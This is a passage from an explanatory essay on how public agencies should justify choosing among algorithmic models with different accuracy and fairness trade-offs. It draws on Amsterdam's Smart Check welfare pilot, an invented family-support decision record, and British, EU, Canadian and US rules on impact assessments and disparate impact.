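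The city could also have spent the money differently. It estimated the cost of Smart Check at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled that a colleague had suggested hiring more staff for personal contact with residents. Weerts suggests that preventing fraud might be more efficient than paying for the experts and upkeep that a sound model needs. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would use similar technology to help people, and a wrong flag would do much less harm.

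These options have to be listed early to be considered fairly. Amsterdam's city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Officials had already worked on it for years, and IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

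## What must an agency say to justify its choice?

An agency can publish a lot about a model without justifying its choice. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists three advantages: more equal treatment, better detection and fewer needless investigations. The city doesn't name any other model it considered or anything that anyone would lose. It reports that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the old process on "almost all" sensitive characteristics but doesn't name the exceptions, so residents can't tell whether they belong to a group that fares worse. The city marks the system as out of use without giving a reason. It last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot, but left in a promise to make a decision once the pilot is complete.

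To justify its choice of model, an agency has to give the people who lose by that choice a reason they could examine and dispute. Reporting which model it uses and how well it works doesn't do this. The agency also has to name the models it rejected and explain what it gave up by rejecting them, who bears that loss, and why the loss is acceptable in this programme. Chor and colleagues want stakeholders to justify their choice of model and the agency to explain how and why it picked its fairness measure, but they don't set out what would make a justification good enough.

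### Why "we balanced the criteria" fails

To justify its choice, an agency must give a reason to prefer the chosen model to the others. Suppose the hypothetical agency chooses model B and announces that it "balanced accuracy, fairness and interpretability". It could have said the same about A, C or D, so the statement doesn't explain why it chose B.

A floor of 0.80 on the recall ratio is a better justification, because it leads only to B. But people will then ask why the floor is 0.80. The agency might cite the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 American guidelines on hiring. Under that rule, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. However, the rule concerns selection rates, not recall, and it helps regulators decide when to look more closely, so it doesn't establish that a recall ratio of 0.80 is enough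 for a family support programme.

The agency needs a reason that comes from its own programme, especially because it gave up four families for the first gain of 0.20 but won't give up three for the second. Suppose a local charity already supports six families in need each month, all from the disadvantaged group and none on the models' lists. Model B finds about 24.5 of the 220 families in need in that group, so with the charity's six, about 30.5 get help, or 13.9%. In the comparison group, B finds about 33.5 of 240, which is also 13.9%.

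| Model | Correctly chosen families | Recall ratio of the list | Recall ratio with outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| B | 58 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | 55 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| D | 57 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The agency can now defend a floor of 0.80, because at that level the list and the outreach together give both groups the same chance of help. With C, the agency would find three fewer families and create a gap in the other direction. Critics can still object that the charity's help is worth less than the agency's, or that a public body should not rely on a charity to make its service fair. Because the agency has stated its reason, it can answer these objections or change its mind.

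### A sample record for model B

The record below is invented, like the models and the charity.

> From 1 March, we will use model B to draw up our monthly list of 100 families. The programme director chose it after meeting a panel of caseworkers and a panel of parents. The figures for each model are averages from six past periods, and chance could easily shift each count of families by two in either direction. Model A finds 62 families in need, four more than B. Compared with A, we expect B to miss six or seven more families a month in the comparison group and reach two or three more in the disadvantaged group. Under A, a family in need in the disadvantaged group would be 60% as likely to get a place as other families in need, or 76% as likely to get help if we count the charity's outreach. Our review of case files found that this gap comes mainly from our records, which contain less about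 families who have had little contact with us. We do not think those families should lose places because of our records. The comparison group will still do better than it does now, with about 33 families in need on the list each month instead of 20. Model C finds 55 families and gives both groups equal recall on our list, but the charity's outreach already closes the gap that remains under B. With that outreach, C would favour the disadvantaged group, and we have no reason to miss three more families to achieve that. The parents' panel preferred model D, a scorecard that staff can add up on paper. B finds one more family than D and its recall ratio is 0.05 better, differences that may be due to chance. We would have chosen D if it had helped staff catch more mistakes. In a three-month trial, caseworkers using D caught 21 of 60 errors that we had planted in practice files, while caseworkers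 using B, with a page listing the records that most affected each score, caught 23. We therefore chose the model that probably finds more families. Families lose the chance to see their score worked out in front of them, but they can ask for the page, correct any record on it and have a caseworker review the result. A version of A with separate cut-offs for each group finds 61 families at a recall ratio of 0.81, but our lawyers advised against separate cut-offs. We will review this decision after a year, or sooner if the charity supports fewer than four families a month for three months in a row, if B finds fewer than 48 families in any test period, if our number of places changes by more than a fifth, or if the legal advice changes.

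The case for refusing D is the weakest part of the agency's record. A parent who thinks families are owed a score they can check will not be persuaded by a trial of how many errors caseworkers catch. The record doesn't refute that view, but it does include the parents' preference and show that the agency gave priority to a probable extra family each month. The refusal of C depends on the charity's outreach, so the agency has to reconsider C if that outreach shrinks. The record should include a similar trigger for reconsideration wherever a reason depends on a fact that could change.

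### What official texts ask for

In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, tells senior managers that they can't delegate decisions about trade-offs to data scientists. They should document trade-offs to an "auditable standard", including their reasons for rejecting technical approaches, the criteria they put first and the rationale for the final decision. An independent process should approve that decision. The sample record would fall short on independent approval, because the director who runs the programme also chose the model.

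The law also requires a data protection impact assessment for most uses of AI on personal data. The ICO expects organisations to use it to show that they considered less risky alternatives and to explain why they didn't choose them. The ICO accepts that fairness and privacy are often hard to quantify, but adds that "you still need to justify your choices". If no acceptable balance is possible, the organisation should be ready to stop using the system.

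Most of this guidance was written before Britain changed its data protection law in 2025. The ICO must now write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take the code into account. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described work on the code as forthcoming.

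The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST argues there, much as Chor and colleagues do, that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and that the resolution should be transparent and "appropriately justifiable". It leaves organisations to work out what a justification should contain. It also advises them to consider viable alternatives that do not use AI. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

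Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, even when a system only helps an official to decide. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire covers non-automated alternatives and trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. But many of the answers earn points, and the total determines which safeguards the department must adopt, so a serious risk to one group can fail to trigger stronger safeguards if other answers score low. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that avoids this problem. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The method appears to come from *Fundamental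 Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system, including models that help decide who is eligible for public assistance. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in use by that date come under the rules when their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The assessment template is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks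 feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, an agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs. The list does not include the models the agency rejected, so an agency that chose B could apparently comply without mentioning A, C or D.

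### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

American discrimination law can require an organisation to defend its choice against the alternatives. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that applies the same rule to everyone may be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately. In an employment case, the claimant must first show the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its needs.

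If the invented agency faced a similar test and had chosen A, a claimant could propose B. The two sides would then argue about whether a model that finds 58 families instead of 62 still meets the programme's needs. If the agency had chosen B, the claimant could propose C. The law doesn't specify how to trade the number of families found against the recall ratio, so the agency would need to defend its choice with the same reasons it gave in its record.

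After searching a large grid, an agency can say that it found no better model among the 5,000 it trained, but not that none exists. Wilms and Heitz point out that methods which examine only some kinds of decision rule can't settle whether a better rule exists. Their own benchmark includes rules with separate cut-offs for each group, so an agency might learn from it that a fairer and equally accurate rule exists but have no lawful way to use it.

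The federal government turned against disparate impact in 2025. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Only the government could enforce those rules, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under them. Other federal departments have their own Title VI rules, so a child welfare agency has to check the rules of each department that funds it. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private claimants can still bring disparate impact cases about jobs and housing. Some states also have their own disparate impact laws.

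The law also restricts how an agency may correct a disparity. In 1991 Congress banned different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. When a public agency uses race to decide who gets a benefit, American courts apply their strictest test. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Separate cut-offs by race are therefore very risky for an American agency, while cut-offs by income are less so. In Britain, a lower cut-off for one racial group is likely to be unlawful direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action. The EU's July 2026 amendment allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so the amendment is more useful for testing a model than for applying separate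 cut-offs every month.

Choosing B over A is legally safer than using separate cut-offs because B applies one rule to everyone, but it may still be challenged in the United States. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against using neutral criteria as proxies for race. A federal appeals court was more lenient in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy even though the school board had wanted more diversity. The agency's records could help a claimant whether they show that it chose B to narrow a racial gap or that it knew about B and chose A, so lawyers may advise it to write down less.

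### Keeping the record from becoming a formality

Staff can learn to complete any form without changing what they do. Amsterdam carried out at least four risk assessments of Smart Check, including one on data protection and one on human rights, but they did not prevent the problems in the pilot. The European Commission plans to turn its template into an online tool that agencies can fill in easily. That will save time, but may also make standard text easier to reuse.

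The people who made the choice may also write the record afterwards to rationalise it. The agency can guard against this by asking someone who preferred another model to confirm that the record states their case fairly, or to add a dissent. In the sample record, a member of the parents' panel could do this for D.

Publishing the documentation lets outsiders look for what the agency left out. In the lung transplant dispute, critics could object to a specific change because the weights were public. Chor and colleagues recommend publishing the documentation wherever possible, along with the code but not the case data. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central government departments must follow, includes a field for alternatives considered. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, an agency must send the results of its impact assessment to a regulator, and most public authorities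 will also have to enter a summary in a public database.

People also need a way to act on what they read. In draft guidance, the ICO described Britain's new rules on automated decisions as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. People can ask for human review and contest the outcome. But these rights apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they may not cover a list that caseworkers properly review. They also concern one person's case, so a family could use them to correct a wrong record but not to argue that the agency should have chosen model A.

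Many families will not know that they have anything to challenge. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that people are often unaware when AI is used in ways that affect them, and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress. A family that model A would have selected but model B did not has no way of finding out. The agency should therefore let organisations that represent families ask it to reopen the choice of model. For individual errors, Chor and colleagues suggest a remedy such as extra outreach to a child who missed out on a service.

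Triggers commit the agency to reconsider its choice even if nobody complains, but they have to allow for chance. If B's true average is 58 families per test period, an agency that reopened the decision whenever the count fell below 58 would do so nearly half the time, even though nothing was wrong. With a trigger of fewer than 48, as in the sample record, it would reopen the decision by chance in about one period in 60.

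If the support works, fewer of the families on the list will have the outcome that B predicts. B will then look less accurate than it is, which can set off the trigger. The agency can check for this by following families just below the cut-off, whom it had no room to help. If they need support about as often as B predicted, B is probably still sound.
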